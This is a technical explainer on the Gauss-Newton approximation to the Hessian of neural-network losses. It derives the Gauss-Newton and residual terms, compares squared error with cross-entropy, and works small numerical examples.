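# The Gauss-Newton approximation of the Hessian in neural networks: squared error, cross-entropy and the term that is left out

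## Hessians, Jacobians and the two losses

The Gauss-Newton approximation estimates how a loss function curves. In machine learning, the loss measures how badly a neural network fits its training data, and training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers inside it, to reduce the loss. The first derivatives of the loss give its slope at the current weights. The second derivatives give its curvature, or how the slope changes as the weights change, and they form a matrix called the Hessian. The Hessian of a network's loss is the sum of two terms, one of which needs only first derivatives of the network. The Gauss-Newton approximation keeps that term and drops the other. Astronomers used the method to fit orbits in the nineteenth century, and researchers now apply versions of it to language models with billions of weights.

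The accuracy of the Gauss-Newton approximation depends in part on the loss. Most current practice uses either squared error, for predicting quantities, or cross-entropy, for choosing among classes. Predicting the next word of a text uses cross-entropy, with one class for each word or word fragment in the vocabulary.

### Outputs and losses

A neural network takes an input, such as an image, and combines it with the weights $w$ to produce a vector of outputs $f = (f_1, \dots, f_K)$. For one training example with target vector $y$, squared error is half the squared distance between output and target:

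$$\ell = \tfrac12 \sum_k (f_k - y_k)^2.$$

An output of (3, 1) against a target of (1, 2) gives a loss of ½(4 + 1) = 2.5.

In classification the outputs are raw scores, one per class, and the usual name for them is logits. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}.$$

Logits of (2, 1, 0) become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding the same constant to all three logits does not change the probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the network's probability for the correct class $c$, or $\ell = -\log p_c$. With these logits the loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is.

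Both losses can be read as negative log-probabilities, as the tutorial *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025) explains. Cross-entropy is a negative log-probability by definition. Half the squared distance is too, up to a constant, if the target is drawn from a normal distribution with variance one centred on the network's output.

Both losses are also convex in the outputs, so a graph of the loss against $f$ never bends downward. As a function of the weights, the loss can bend either way, because the outputs are a nonlinear function of the weights. The training loss $L(w)$ is the average of $\ell$ over all examples.

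### Gradient, Jacobian and Hessian

The gradient $g$ of the training loss is the list of its first derivatives, one per weight. It points in the direction of steepest increase, so gradient descent, the simplest training method, repeatedly multiplies it by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weights.

The Jacobian $J$ holds the first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, with one row per output and one column per weight. For example, a toy network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by a second has output $f = w_1 w_2$ for an input of 1, so its Jacobian is the single row $(w_2, w_1)$. At weights (2, 3) this row is (3, 2), so raising the first weight by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.03.

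The Hessian $H$ has one row and one column for every weight. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which the slope in weight $i$ changes as weight $j$ moves, and the matrix is symmetric because the order of differentiation makes no difference. Slope and curvature together give a local picture of the loss after a small step $d$:

$$L(w + d) \approx L(w) + g^\top d + \tfrac12\, d^\top H d.$$

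Two functions of two weights show what the Hessian can look like. The first is a bowl, $L = \tfrac12(10 w_1^2 + w_2^2)$, with gradient $(10w_1, w_2)$ and Hessian

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The bowl is steep along the first axis and shallow along the second. The numbers 10 and 1 are the eigenvalues of $H$. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretch factor. For a Hessian, the eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss along that direction. A Hessian over a million weights has a million eigenvalues, with eigenvectors at right angles to one another. Together the eigenvalues are called the spectrum, and the largest is called the sharpness.

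The second function is a saddle, $L = \tfrac12(w_1^2 - w_2^2)$. Its Hessian has eigenvalues 1 and −1, so moving away from the origin, the loss rises along the $w_1$ axis and falls along the $w_2$ axis. A negative eigenvalue means that the curvature is negative along the corresponding eigenvector. A symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues is called positive semidefinite, and some of its eigenvalues may be zero.

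Even the toy network has a saddle. With squared error and a target of 1, its loss is $\tfrac12(w_1w_2 - 1)^2$. The saddle is at the origin, where the Hessian has eigenvalues 1 and −1, because raising both weights together lowers the loss while raising one and lowering the other increases it. At weights (1, 1) the network fits its target exactly, and the eigenvalues are 2 and 0. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount, which leaves their product unchanged to first order. Squared error is convex in the output, so the negative curvature at the origin comes entirely from the multiplication of weights inside the network.

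### What curvature is for

Choosing update steps is the oldest use. On the bowl above, each step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $w_1$ by $1 - 10\eta$ and $w_2$ by $1 - \eta$. If the learning rate is above 0.2, $w_1$ overshoots by more each time and diverges. If it is below 0.2, both weights converge, but $w_2$ shrinks by less than 20% per step. The same holds for convex quadratics of any size. According to course notes from the University of Toronto, the largest eigenvalue limits the step, and progress is much slower along directions of low curvature.

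Newton's method removes the imbalance by multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the Hessian, which divides the slope along each eigenvector by the curvature in that direction. It reaches the bottom of the bowl in one step, but it fails on the saddle because dividing by −1 reverses the second component of the step and moves the weights uphill to the saddle point. This is the main practical reason to use a positive semidefinite substitute for the Hessian.

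Other uses of curvature matrices involve the same division. *Position* (Dangel, Eschenhagen and colleagues, 2025), a paper about software for these matrices, lists training-data attribution, uncertainty estimates and the pruning of unneeded weights among them. Influence functions, the best-known attribution tool, estimate how a prediction would shift if one training example counted for slightly more or less. The estimate contains the inverse Hessian because a weight change raises the loss only slightly where curvature is low. A common way to estimate uncertainty treats the plausible weights as a Gaussian distribution around the trained ones, wide in flat directions and narrow in steep ones. A negative eigenvalue would give this distribution a negative variance, which is impossible. A zero eigenvalue would make it infinitely wide, so practitioners add a small constant to every eigenvalue before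 inverting, a step called damping.

### Curvature without the matrix

A model with a billion weights has a Hessian with 10^18 entries. Storing them at four bytes each would take four million terabytes, or half that if symmetry is used. Pearlmutter (1993), in *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian*, already called storing the matrix impractical for large networks, and avoided forming it because most uses of the Hessian need only its product with a chosen vector $v$.

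The product $Hv$ is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move in the direction $v$. One can therefore estimate it by computing the gradient at $w$ and at $w + rv$ for a small number $r$, subtracting, and dividing by $r$. On the bowl, with $v = (1, 1)$ and $r = 0.01$, the gradient changes by (0.1, 0.01), and dividing by 0.01 gives (10, 1), which is exactly $Hv$. On a real network, $r$ is hard to choose. If it is large, the result averages the curvature over a stretch of weight space, and if it is tiny, subtracting two nearly equal gradients loses most of the significant digits.

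Pearlmutter avoided the choice by taking the limit analytically. Differentiating each equation of the gradient computation in the direction $v$ gives a second set of equations, about as long as the first, that computes $Hv$ without approximation. The number of operations grows in proportion to the number of weights, whereas for multiplying by a stored Hessian it would grow with the square of the number of weights. In modern software the product takes two to four times as long as a gradient and two to three times the memory, according to measurements that Dangel and colleagues cite.

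The cruder method of subtracting gradients is in use again for the largest models, whose weights are split across many processors. In *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, Granziol and Juarev (2026) apply it to open models of up to 100 billion parameters. They compute the gradient a small step forward and a small step backward along $v$ and subtract, so each product takes two ordinary gradient passes and each processor shifts only its own share of the weights. They estimate the typical error of a product at about 10^−5 in 32-bit arithmetic and about 10^−2 in the 16-bit format common in training, which is a reason to interpret small eigenvalues from low-precision runs with care.

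Hessian-vector products are enough to estimate the Hessian's whole spectrum. The Lanczos method starts from a random vector. At each step it multiplies the latest vector by the Hessian and keeps only the part of the result orthogonal to the vectors it already has. After $m$ steps this produces a small $m$-by-$m$ matrix. Each eigenvalue of this matrix represents a group of the Hessian's eigenvalues, and the squared first entry of its eigenvector estimates the share of the spectrum in that group.

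Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019), in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, compared the method's estimate of the eigenvalue density with an exact calculation on a digit-recognition network of 15,910 weights, small enough for this to be feasible. With 90 steps per starting vector, the area between the estimated and exact curves was about 0.0012, where two curves with no overlap would give 2. Both curves were slightly smoothed, so the test is weak evidence of the method's accuracy for eigenvalues packed closely around zero, where most of a network's eigenvalues lie.

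Resolution near zero depends on the number of steps. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) took 1,200 steps on a language model with 150 million parameters, whose Hessian would have more than 2 × 10^16 entries. By a rule of thumb that agreed with their error bands, this resolves eigenvalues down to about 1.5 million times smaller than the largest. They had to store 750 gigabytes of vectors across 16 graphics processors. Their estimates were less certain for the Hessian than for its Gauss-Newton part. They attribute this to the Hessian's negative eigenvalues, because the method has to find both ends of the spectrum before it can resolve the middle. They also point out that the spectra of much larger models, including those by Granziol and Juarev, come from only 10 to 20 steps and are poorly resolved near zero.

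### From Gauss to neural networks

Carl Friedrich Gauss published the original method in 1809, in a treatise on the motion of heavenly bodies. Six numbers describe an orbit, and Gauss sought the six that minimise the sum of squared gaps between predicted and observed positions. Newton's method would require second derivatives of the orbit formula. Gauss instead replaced the formula with its linear approximation around the current guess, solved the linear problem, and repeated from the new guess.

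Gauss-Newton steps can be far too long when the guess is poor or the matrix is nearly singular. In 1944 Kenneth Levenberg added a multiple of the identity matrix before inverting, and Donald Marquardt arrived at the same idea independently in 1963. A large multiple gives a short gradient descent step, and a small one gives nearly the full Gauss-Newton step. The damping of curvature matrices in neural networks comes from this method.

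Schraudolph (2002), in *Fast Curvature Matrix-Vector Products for Second-Order Gradient Descent*, extended the Gauss-Newton method from sums of squares to other losses that are convex in the outputs, including cross-entropy, and computed matrix-vector products with the resulting matrix in time proportional to the number of weights. James Martens found in 2010 that these products need about half the memory of Hessian-vector products and run nearly twice as fast. Dangel and colleagues give this as one advantage of the approximation, along with its being positive semidefinite.

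### Factors of two and averages

Papers and software use different constants in the loss, which can make published eigenvalues differ by a large factor. The squared error defined above has a factor of one half and sums over outputs, and the training loss averages over examples. PyTorch's default squared error omits the half and divides by the number of outputs as well as the number of examples. For a network with ten outputs, this makes the loss and every second derivative one fifth as large, so a sharpness of 50 under the first convention is 10 under PyTorch's. Cross-entropy has no factor of one half to include or omit, but when each example is a sequence of words, PyTorch's default divides by the total number of words, whereas some authors sum over the sequence. Dangel and colleagues advise keeping the loss formula and the scaling factor separate in code for this reason.

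Such a factor multiplies the Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix equally, so changing the convention does not change the ratio between them. A damping constant does not scale with them, so the same value can be negligible in one program and dominant in another.

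## How the Hessian splits into a Gauss-Newton term and a residual term

Applying the chain rule twice splits the Hessian of a network's loss into two matrices. The Gauss-Newton term contains the curvature of the loss as a function of the outputs, and the residual term contains the curvature of the outputs as functions of the weights.

### The derivation

Suppose first that the network has one weight and one output. The loss on one example is $\ell(f(w))$, and its slope is $\ell'(f)\,f'(w)$. Both factors change as $w$ moves, so the second derivative has two terms:

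$$\frac{d^2\ell}{dw^2} = \ell''(f)\,f'(w)^2 + \ell'(f)\,f''(w).$$

Only the right-hand term contains the network's second derivative, $f''$, multiplied by the derivative of the loss with respect to the output.

With $K$ outputs and many weights, the slope in weight $i$ is a sum over outputs, $\sum_k \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial f_k}\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial w_i}$. Differentiating it with respect to weight $j$ gives

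$$\frac{\partial^2 \ell}{\partial w_i\,\partial w_j} = \sum_{k,l} \frac{\partial f_k}{\partial w_i}\,\frac{\partial^2 \ell}{\partial f_k\,\partial f_l}\,\frac{\partial f_l}{\partial w_j} + \sum_k \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial f_k}\,\frac{\partial^2 f_k}{\partial w_i\,\partial w_j}.$$

Two abbreviations shorten this. The output Hessian $A$ is the $K$-by-$K$ matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. The output error $\delta_k$ is the first derivative of the loss with respect to output $k$. For squared error it is the prediction minus the target, and for cross-entropy it is the predicted probability minus 1 for the correct class and minus 0 for every other class. The Hessian of the loss on one example is then $J^\top A J + \sum_k \delta_k \nabla^2 f_k$, and averaging over $N$ examples gives

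$$H = G + R, \qquad G = \frac1N\sum_{n} J_n^\top A_n J_n, \qquad R = \frac1N\sum_{n}\sum_k \delta_{nk}\,\nabla^2 f_{nk}.$$

$G$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix and $R$ is the residual term. Ren and Goldfarb (2019), in *Efficient Subsampled Gauss-Newton and Natural Gradient Methods for Training Neural Networks*, derive the approximation in the same order. They write out the Hessian for one data point, ignore the sum of the terms $\delta_k \nabla^2 f_k$, and average what remains.

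The equation $H = G + R$ is exact wherever the network has second derivatives, both at random initial weights and at the end of training. The only approximation in Gauss-Newton is setting $R$ to zero. Practitioners often approximate $G$ too, by estimating it from a sample of the data or by ignoring curvature between layers, but those errors are separate from the omission of $R$.

The split depends on where the network ends and the loss begins. The derivation works for any way of writing the training loss as an outer function of an inner one, and moving the boundary between them changes $G$ and $R$ but not $H$. If the loss were counted as the network's last layer, the outer function would be the identity, whose second derivative is zero, so $G$ would be zero and $R$ would be the whole Hessian.

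For this reason Schraudolph advised moving as much of the computation as possible into the loss, as long as the loss stays convex. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, justifies this by noting that $G$ contains all of the loss's second derivatives and none of the network's. In classification, following this advice usually means treating the softmax as part of the loss and the logits as the network's outputs. Gargiani, Diehl and colleagues (2020), in *On the Promise of the Stochastic Generalized Gauss-Newton Method for Training DNNs*, separate the network from the loss at the same point.

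### Names for the residual term

Most papers call $G$ the Gauss-Newton matrix or the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix, but $R$ has no settled name. Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann (2021) coined "functional Hessian" for $R$ in *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps*, and call $G$ the "outer-product Hessian". *Convergence Analysis of Newton's Method for Neural Networks in the Overparameterized Limit* (2026) writes $R$ as $S$ and calls it the "non-convex contribution", while *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (2026) uses "curvature-residual term".

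The letter $H$ causes the most confusion. *Practical Topics in Optimization* (2025) appears to use it for the dropped term, and some papers on network spectra write the full Hessian as $G + H$. *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures* (2026) calls the residual $H^T$, but it makes a related split of the second derivatives with respect to the signals inside the network instead of the weights.

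### G as the Hessian of a linearised network

Linearising a neural network, as Gauss linearised his orbit formula, also leads to $G$. Let $w_0$ be the current weights, and replace the network with its first-order expansion,

$$\tilde f(w) = f(w_0) + J\,(w - w_0).$$

The linearised network has the same outputs and Jacobian at $w_0$ as the original, so it has the same Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ there. Its outputs are linear in the weights, so their second derivatives are zero, and so is its residual term. The exact Hessian of its loss at $w_0$ is therefore $G$. This holds for any twice-differentiable loss. For the same reason, $H$ and $G$ are equal if the function inside the loss is linear, as *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) notes. Examples are linear regression and softmax regression, a classifier whose logits are linear in its weights.

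*Dual Gauss-Newton Directions for Deep Learning* (Roulet and Blondel, 2023) separates linearising the network from expanding the loss to second order. Linearising only the network gives a convex function of the weights, because a convex loss composed with a linear function is convex. Replacing the loss with its second-order expansion around the current outputs then gives a quadratic whose matrix is $J^\top A J$. With squared error the expansion changes nothing, as the loss is already quadratic. With cross-entropy the two functions have the same value, slope and curvature at $w_0$ but differ further away.

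For squared error, $G$ is also the exact Hessian, at the current weights, of the loss obtained by replacing every target with the network's current output. This replacement makes all output errors zero, so $R$ vanishes, while the Jacobian and the output Hessian stay the same. *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks* gives this identity for a loss that measures the squared drift of a network from its own outputs on the training inputs. The eigenvalues of $G$ thus measure how fast the outputs change as the weights move along each eigenvector, regardless of how well the outputs match the targets.

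Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, use a drift loss of this kind to find networks that behave alike but work differently internally. From a trained network, they step along directions with Hessian eigenvalues close to zero. A zero eigenvalue rules out only second-order changes in the loss, so after each step they run a little gradient descent on the drift loss to bring the outputs back. They tested this on small recurrent networks trained to remember three binary values. The networks stored the eight possible combinations as eight fixed points of their internal state. In walks that followed flat directions at random, a continuous surface with eight regions replaced the fixed points, while the task loss stayed below 0.01.

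### Why G has no negative eigenvalues

Take any direction $v$ in weight space and let $u_n = J_n v$, the rate at which the outputs on example $n$ change as the weights move along $v$. Then

$$v^\top G v = \frac1N \sum_n u_n^\top A_n u_n.$$

If the loss is convex in the outputs, every $A_n$ is positive semidefinite, so every term of the sum is zero or positive. The curvature of $G$ along $v$ is therefore never negative, so $G$ is positive semidefinite too. The proof places no condition on the network.

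A direction $v$ is flat under $G$ when $v^\top G v = 0$. With squared error the output Hessian is the identity, so this happens only if moving along $v$ leaves every output on every example unchanged to first order. Large networks have many such directions. The Jacobians of $N$ examples with $K$ outputs each have $NK$ rows in total, so $G$ has at most $NK$ nonzero eigenvalues however many weights the network has. For a batch of 32 examples and ten classes, that is at most 320. Korbit, Adeoye and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Gauss-Newton Optimization for Training Deep Neural Networks*, use this to solve a linear system with one equation for each output of each example instead of one for each weight. They still need damping, since $G$ has zero eigenvalues whenever the weights outnumber the rows.

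Unlike $G$, $R$ can add negative curvature as well as positive, because an output can bend up in one direction and down in another, and an output error can have either sign. $G$ is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the Hessian $H$. Martens makes this point, and speculates that leaving $R$ out may have an advantage. Each example contributes only non-negative curvature to $G$, so contributions from different examples cannot cancel, and a small sample of the data should estimate $G$ more reliably than it estimates $H$.

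### Two weights and a target of 4

The toy network that multiplies its two weights is small enough to compute everything by hand. Call the weights $a$ and $b$, so that the output is $z = ab$, and let the loss be $\tfrac12(z-4)^2$. At $a = b = 1$ the output is 1, the output error is −3 and the loss is 4.5. The Jacobian is the row $(b, a) = (1, 1)$, and the output Hessian is the number 1. The second derivative of $ab$ is 1 when one derivative is in $a$ and the other in $b$, and 0 otherwise. Hence

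$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R = -3\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H = G + R = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -2 \\ -2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

All three matrices have eigenvectors $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. Along $(1, 1)$, where both weights grow together, $G$ has eigenvalue 2 and $H$ has −1, so the approximation gives the curvature the wrong sign. Along $(1, -1)$, where one weight grows as the other shrinks, $G$ has eigenvalue 0 and $H$ has 3, so the approximation misses the curvature.

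Small steps confirm this. Raising both weights to 1.1 gives an output of 1.21 and a loss of about 3.89. The slope alone predicts 3.90. Adding the second-order term from $H$ changes the prediction to 3.89, while adding the one from $G$ changes it to 3.92. Moving to $(1.1, 0.9)$ gives an output of 0.99 and a loss of about 4.53. $H$ predicts this increase, but $G$ predicts that the loss stays at 4.5.

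The target does not enter $G$ at all under squared error. With a target of 1 in place of 4, the network would fit exactly at $a = b = 1$, and the same $G$ would be the whole Hessian. (Under cross-entropy the output Hessian changes with the output, so the numbers come out differently.) How wrong $G$ is depends on how far the output is from the target, which one can follow by moving along the line $a = b$:

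| Weights $(a, b)$ | Output error | $G$ along (1, 1) | $H$ along (1, 1) | $G$ along (1, −1) | $H$ along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −4 | 0 | −4 | 0 | 4 |
| (1, 1) | −3 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| (1.5, 1.5) | −1.75 | 4.5 | 2.75 | 0 | 1.75 |
| (2, 2) | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| (2.5, 2.5) | 2.25 | 12.5 | 14.75 | 0 | −2.25 |

The Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix are equal at $(2, 2)$, where the output equals the target. When the output exceeds the target, the error changes sign and so does $R$, which moves the direction of negative curvature in $R$ from $(1, 1)$ to $(1, -1)$.

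The first row is a saddle, where $G$ is zero because the Jacobian is zero. Close to the saddle $G$ is tiny, so the Gauss-Newton step is very large. At $(0.1, 0.1)$ the eigenvalue of $G$ along $(1, 1)$ is 0.02, and dividing the gradient by it moves both weights to about 20. The loss rises from about 8 to about 79,000. Crystallographers know the same problem from fitting models of crystal structures to measurements by least squares. Prince and Boggs (2006), in *Recommendations*, a section of the *International Tables for Crystallography*, warn that the Gauss-Newton algorithm does particularly badly near a saddle point. They say this happens when someone refines a symmetric model until it converges and then replaces it with a less symmetric one.

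The example is also an exception to the claim in Martens's paper that $H$ and $G$ coincide wherever the Hessian exists if a network's units are piecewise linear. One such unit is the ReLU, which outputs $\max(0, s)$ for an input $s$. For positive $a$, the product $ab$ is the output of a network with one ReLU unit between its two weights. $R$ is not zero for this network because multiplying weights from different layers creates curvature, even though the ReLU itself has none.

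### The only quadratic with the right zeros

A single squared error is zero wherever the prediction equals the target. This is one equation in $n$ weights, so the zeros normally form a surface of dimension $n - 1$, which in the example is the curve $ab = 4$. Chen (2011) proved in *Hessian Matrix vs. Gauss-Newton Hessian Matrix* that the quadratic model is also zero on a set of dimension $n - 1$, even though it gets the curvature wrong in both directions.

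The quadratic model from $H$ at $(1, 1)$ has no minimum, because it falls without limit as both weights move far enough together. The model from $G$ is $\tfrac12(a + b - 5)^2$, which is never negative and is zero on the line $a + b = 5$. This line meets the curve where the loss itself is zero at $(1, 4)$ and $(4, 1)$, because the output is linear when only one weight moves.

Chen showed that the Gauss-Newton model is the only non-negative convex quadratic approximation that is zero on a flat set of dimension $n - 1$, just as the original loss is zero on a surface of that dimension. A non-negative quadratic that vanishes on such a flat set must be a constant times the square of a linear function. Matching the loss's value and gradient at the current weights determines that function up to its sign, which doesn't affect the square. Chen uses the result to explain why the Gauss-Newton matrix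 often works better than the Hessian far from a solution, even though Newton's method converges faster close to one.

The property holds for each individual squared error, but not necessarily for the average over many examples. That average is zero only where the network fits all of them, and the linearised network may have no such point. The theorem also does not limit the size of $R$.

### How large the residual term can be

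For squared error, the classical limit on the size of $R$ comes from the triangle inequality. Berahas, Cao and Scheinberg (2026), in *Stochastic and Noisy Oracles in Smooth Continuous Optimization*, state it for a sum of squares. In terms of the average over examples, it becomes

$$\|R\| \le \frac{L}{N} \sum_n \sum_k |\delta_{nk}|,$$

where $\|R\|$ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of $R$, and $L$ is a number that no eigenvalue of any $\nabla^2 f_{nk}$ exceeds in absolute value. The same inequality holds for cross-entropy, since $R$ has the same form.

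In the two-weight example, $L$ is 1 and the error is 3, so the bound on $\|R\|$ is 3. The eigenvalues of $R$ are −3 and 3, so $\|R\|$ equals the bound. If the eigenvalues of $H$ and $G$ are each sorted, corresponding ones differ by at most $\|R\|$. Since $G$ has no negative eigenvalues, no eigenvalue of $H$ is below $-\|R\|$.

The bound is small if either of its factors is small. *Variable projection framework for the reduced-rank matrix approximation problem by weighted least-squares* (2025) states that the Gauss-Newton method assumes either that the functions have little curvature or that the errors are small near the solution. According to *Practical Topics in Optimization*, the method converges quadratically if the dropped term is zero at the solution and linearly if it is small enough, and may fail if it is large.

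The two-weight example has a solution with zero error. Starting from $(1, 1)$, the Gauss-Newton steps move both weights to 2.5, then 2.05, then 2.0006, and the output error goes from −3 to 2.25, 0.20 and 0.002.

For a deep network, neither $L$ nor the size of the errors is known in a useful form. $L$ was easy to find above only because $ab$ has constant second derivatives. With a third layer the output is $abc$, and its second derivative in $a$ and $b$ is $c$, so $L$ depends on the weights and has no limit unless the weights do. In a real network each output has a matrix of second derivatives as large as the Hessian, and a language model has one output for each vocabulary entry. The errors are easier to find, since one pass over the training data measures them at the current weights, but nobody knows beforehand how small training will make them. The approximation is only as accurate as the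 current errors allow, and Berahas and colleagues point out that it has no adjustable setting that would improve it, unlike an estimate from subtracted gradients, where one can choose the step.

Even if both factors were known, the inequality would give only a crude bound on $R$. It adds up absolute values, so it ignores any cancellation between positive and negative errors. It also bounds $R$ by the same number in every direction. If that number is well below the largest eigenvalues of $G$, then $H$ must have nearly the same largest eigenvalues. But the number may still be thousands of times larger than the eigenvalues near zero. The inverse in a Newton step is largest in the directions of those small eigenvalues, so a bound that is good enough for estimating the sharpness can be useless for the step.

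Korbit and colleagues justify the approximation by arguing, with citations to earlier work, that $G$ dominates the true Hessian. This is an empirical claim about the networks and training stages examined so far, and the bound cannot establish it. *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis* proposes measuring this directly with the "GN-Gap", which compares the size of the residual block for a pair of layers with that of the corresponding Gauss-Newton block.

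## How squared error and cross-entropy change both terms

The Jacobian and the second derivatives of the outputs depend only on the network, its weights and its inputs. The loss determines the other two factors in the split $H = G + R$, which are the output Hessian $A$ in $G$ and the output error $\delta$ in $R$. Under squared error, $A$ is constant. Under cross-entropy, both $A$ and $\delta$ depend on the predicted probabilities. Both shrink as the network becomes more confident in a correct classification, but when it becomes more confident in a wrong one, $A$ shrinks while $\delta$ grows.

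### Output error and output Hessian

The derivative of squared error with respect to output $k$ is $f_k - y_k$. Differentiating again gives 1 if both derivatives are with respect to the same output and 0 otherwise, so $A$ is the identity matrix.

For cross-entropy, substituting the softmax formula into $-\log p_c$ gives

$$\ell = -f_c + \log \sum_j e^{f_j}.$$

The derivative of the logarithm with respect to $f_k$ is $e^{f_k}/\sum_j e^{f_j}$, which is $p_k$. The term $-f_c$ contributes −1 for the correct class and nothing for the others. The output error is therefore $p - y$, where $y$ is the one-hot label, a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The second derivatives are the rates at which the probabilities change with the logits. Raising $f_k$ changes $p_k$ at the rate $p_k(1 - p_k)$ and every other $p_l$ at the rate $-p_k p_l$.

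| | Squared error | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Output error $\delta$ | $f - y$ | $p - y$ |
| Output Hessian $A$ | identity | $\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$ |
| Eigenvalues of $A$ | all equal to 1 | between 0 and ½ |

For the logits (2, 1, 0), with the first class correct, the output error is about (−0.33, 0.24, 0.09) and the output Hessian is

$$A \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.22 & -0.16 & -0.06 \\ -0.16 & 0.18 & -0.02 \\ -0.06 & -0.02 & 0.08 \end{pmatrix}.$$

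Each row sums to zero because adding the same constant to every logit does not change the probabilities. The matrix therefore always has a zero eigenvalue, with eigenvector (1, 1, 1).

The upper limit of ½ comes from a formula for the curvature along any direction $v$ in the space of logits:

$$v^\top A v = \sum_k p_k v_k^2 - \Big(\sum_k p_k v_k\Big)^2.$$

The quantity $v^\top A v$ is the variance of $v_k$ when class $k$ is drawn with probability $p_k$. *Deciphering Two Training Clocks in Grokking via Deep Linear Network Theory* (2026) uses this to show that $v^\top A v$ is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\|v\|^2$, since a variance is at most a quarter of the squared range and the squared range of the entries of $v$ is at most $2\|v\|^2$. Two classes with probability ½ each reach this limit. If one class has all the probability, $A$ is zero, whether or not that class is the correct one.

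As Korbit and colleagues point out, the gradient for both losses is the transposed Jacobian times the output error. They call the cross-entropy error $p - y$ a pseudo-residual because it takes the place of the squared-error residual $f - y$. The choice of loss introduces a new matrix only at second order.

With two classes, cross-entropy becomes the logistic loss, and a network needs only one logit $z$, since the other can be fixed at 0. The probability of class 1 is then $p = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. The output error is $p - 1$ when the label is class 1 and $p$ when it is the other class, and the output Hessian is the single number $p(1-p)$. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a textbook, explains that $p(1-p)$ reaches its maximum of 0.25 on the decision boundary, where the two classes are equally likely, and falls towards zero on either side.

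### Where the labels enter

Neither output Hessian contains the label. The identity matrix is constant, and $\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$ depends only on the predictions. The Jacobian contains no labels either, so the labels influence $G$ only through the weights, which training has fitted to them. All of their direct effect on curvature is in $R$. Under cross-entropy, the residual term of one example with correct class $c$ is

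$$\sum_k p_k \nabla^2 f_k - \nabla^2 f_c.$$

Changing one example's label from $c$ to another class $c'$ with the weights fixed would change the Hessian by $(\nabla^2 f_c - \nabla^2 f_{c'})/N$ but leave $G$ unchanged.

One can therefore compute $G$ from unlabelled data. Kim, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Inconsistency-Aware Minimization*, use this to measure how sensitive a classifier is to its weights. They look for the weight change of a given small length that alters the predicted probabilities most, which amounts to estimating the largest eigenvalue of $G$. For a small convolutional network trained on the image data set CIFAR-10, the rank correlation with the gap between test and training error was 0.51 for their measure and 0.52 for the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. For a larger network, the correlations were 0.37 and −0.12 respectively. The experiment shows that a label-free curvature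 measure can be useful, but it does not isolate the effect of dropping $R$, since the two measures differ in other ways.

The labels are absent from $G$ because the logits are treated as the network's outputs. Pooladzandi and Zhou (2022), in *Improving Levenberg-Marquardt Algorithm for Neural Networks*, take the probabilities as outputs instead. The loss is then $-\log p_c$, and its output Hessian has a single nonzero entry, $1/p_c^2$, at the correct class. $G$ therefore depends on the labels, and it becomes the average over examples of each example's gradient times its own transpose. Moving the softmax from the loss into the network moves part of the Hessian from $G$ to $R$, the opposite of what Schraudolph advised.

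### Two ways of approaching a perfect fit

Suppose training drives every output error towards zero, a state called interpolation. Under squared error, $R$ then goes to zero while $A$ remains the identity. Unless the Jacobian shrinks too, $G$ does not vanish, and the Hessian converges to it. This is the usual justification for the approximation, and *Theoretical characterisation of the Gauss-Newton conditioning in Neural Networks* (2024) gives it for squared error.

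Under cross-entropy, the factor that multiplies the Jacobians goes to zero as well. Tang, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Quadratic Loss*, compare the two rates. Let $\varepsilon = 1 - p_c$ be the probability that the network gives to the wrong classes. The absolute output errors add up to exactly $2\varepsilon$, since the correct class is short by $\varepsilon$ and the others together have $\varepsilon$ too much. The largest eigenvalue of $A$ is at most the sum of its eigenvalues, $1 - \sum_k p_k^2$, which is at most $2\varepsilon$. Hence, for one example,

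$$\|G\| \le 2\varepsilon\, \|J\|^2, \qquad \|R\| \le 2\varepsilon\, \max_k \|\nabla^2 f_k\|.$$

If the derivatives of the logits stay bounded, both terms go to zero, and so does the Hessian. *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks* (2022) reports that in trained networks, all the eigenvalues of the Hessian fell towards zero near interpolation.

Under cross-entropy, a small $R$ is therefore weak evidence that the approximation is good. Kim and colleagues, for example, prove a bound on test error that replaces the largest eigenvalue of $H$ with that of $G$ and adds a term for the size of $R$. They correctly note that this term vanishes near interpolation, which is enough for their bound because the bound adds the terms together. But $G$ also vanishes there, and anyone who divides by curvature needs to know the relative error, which is the ratio of $R$ to $G$.

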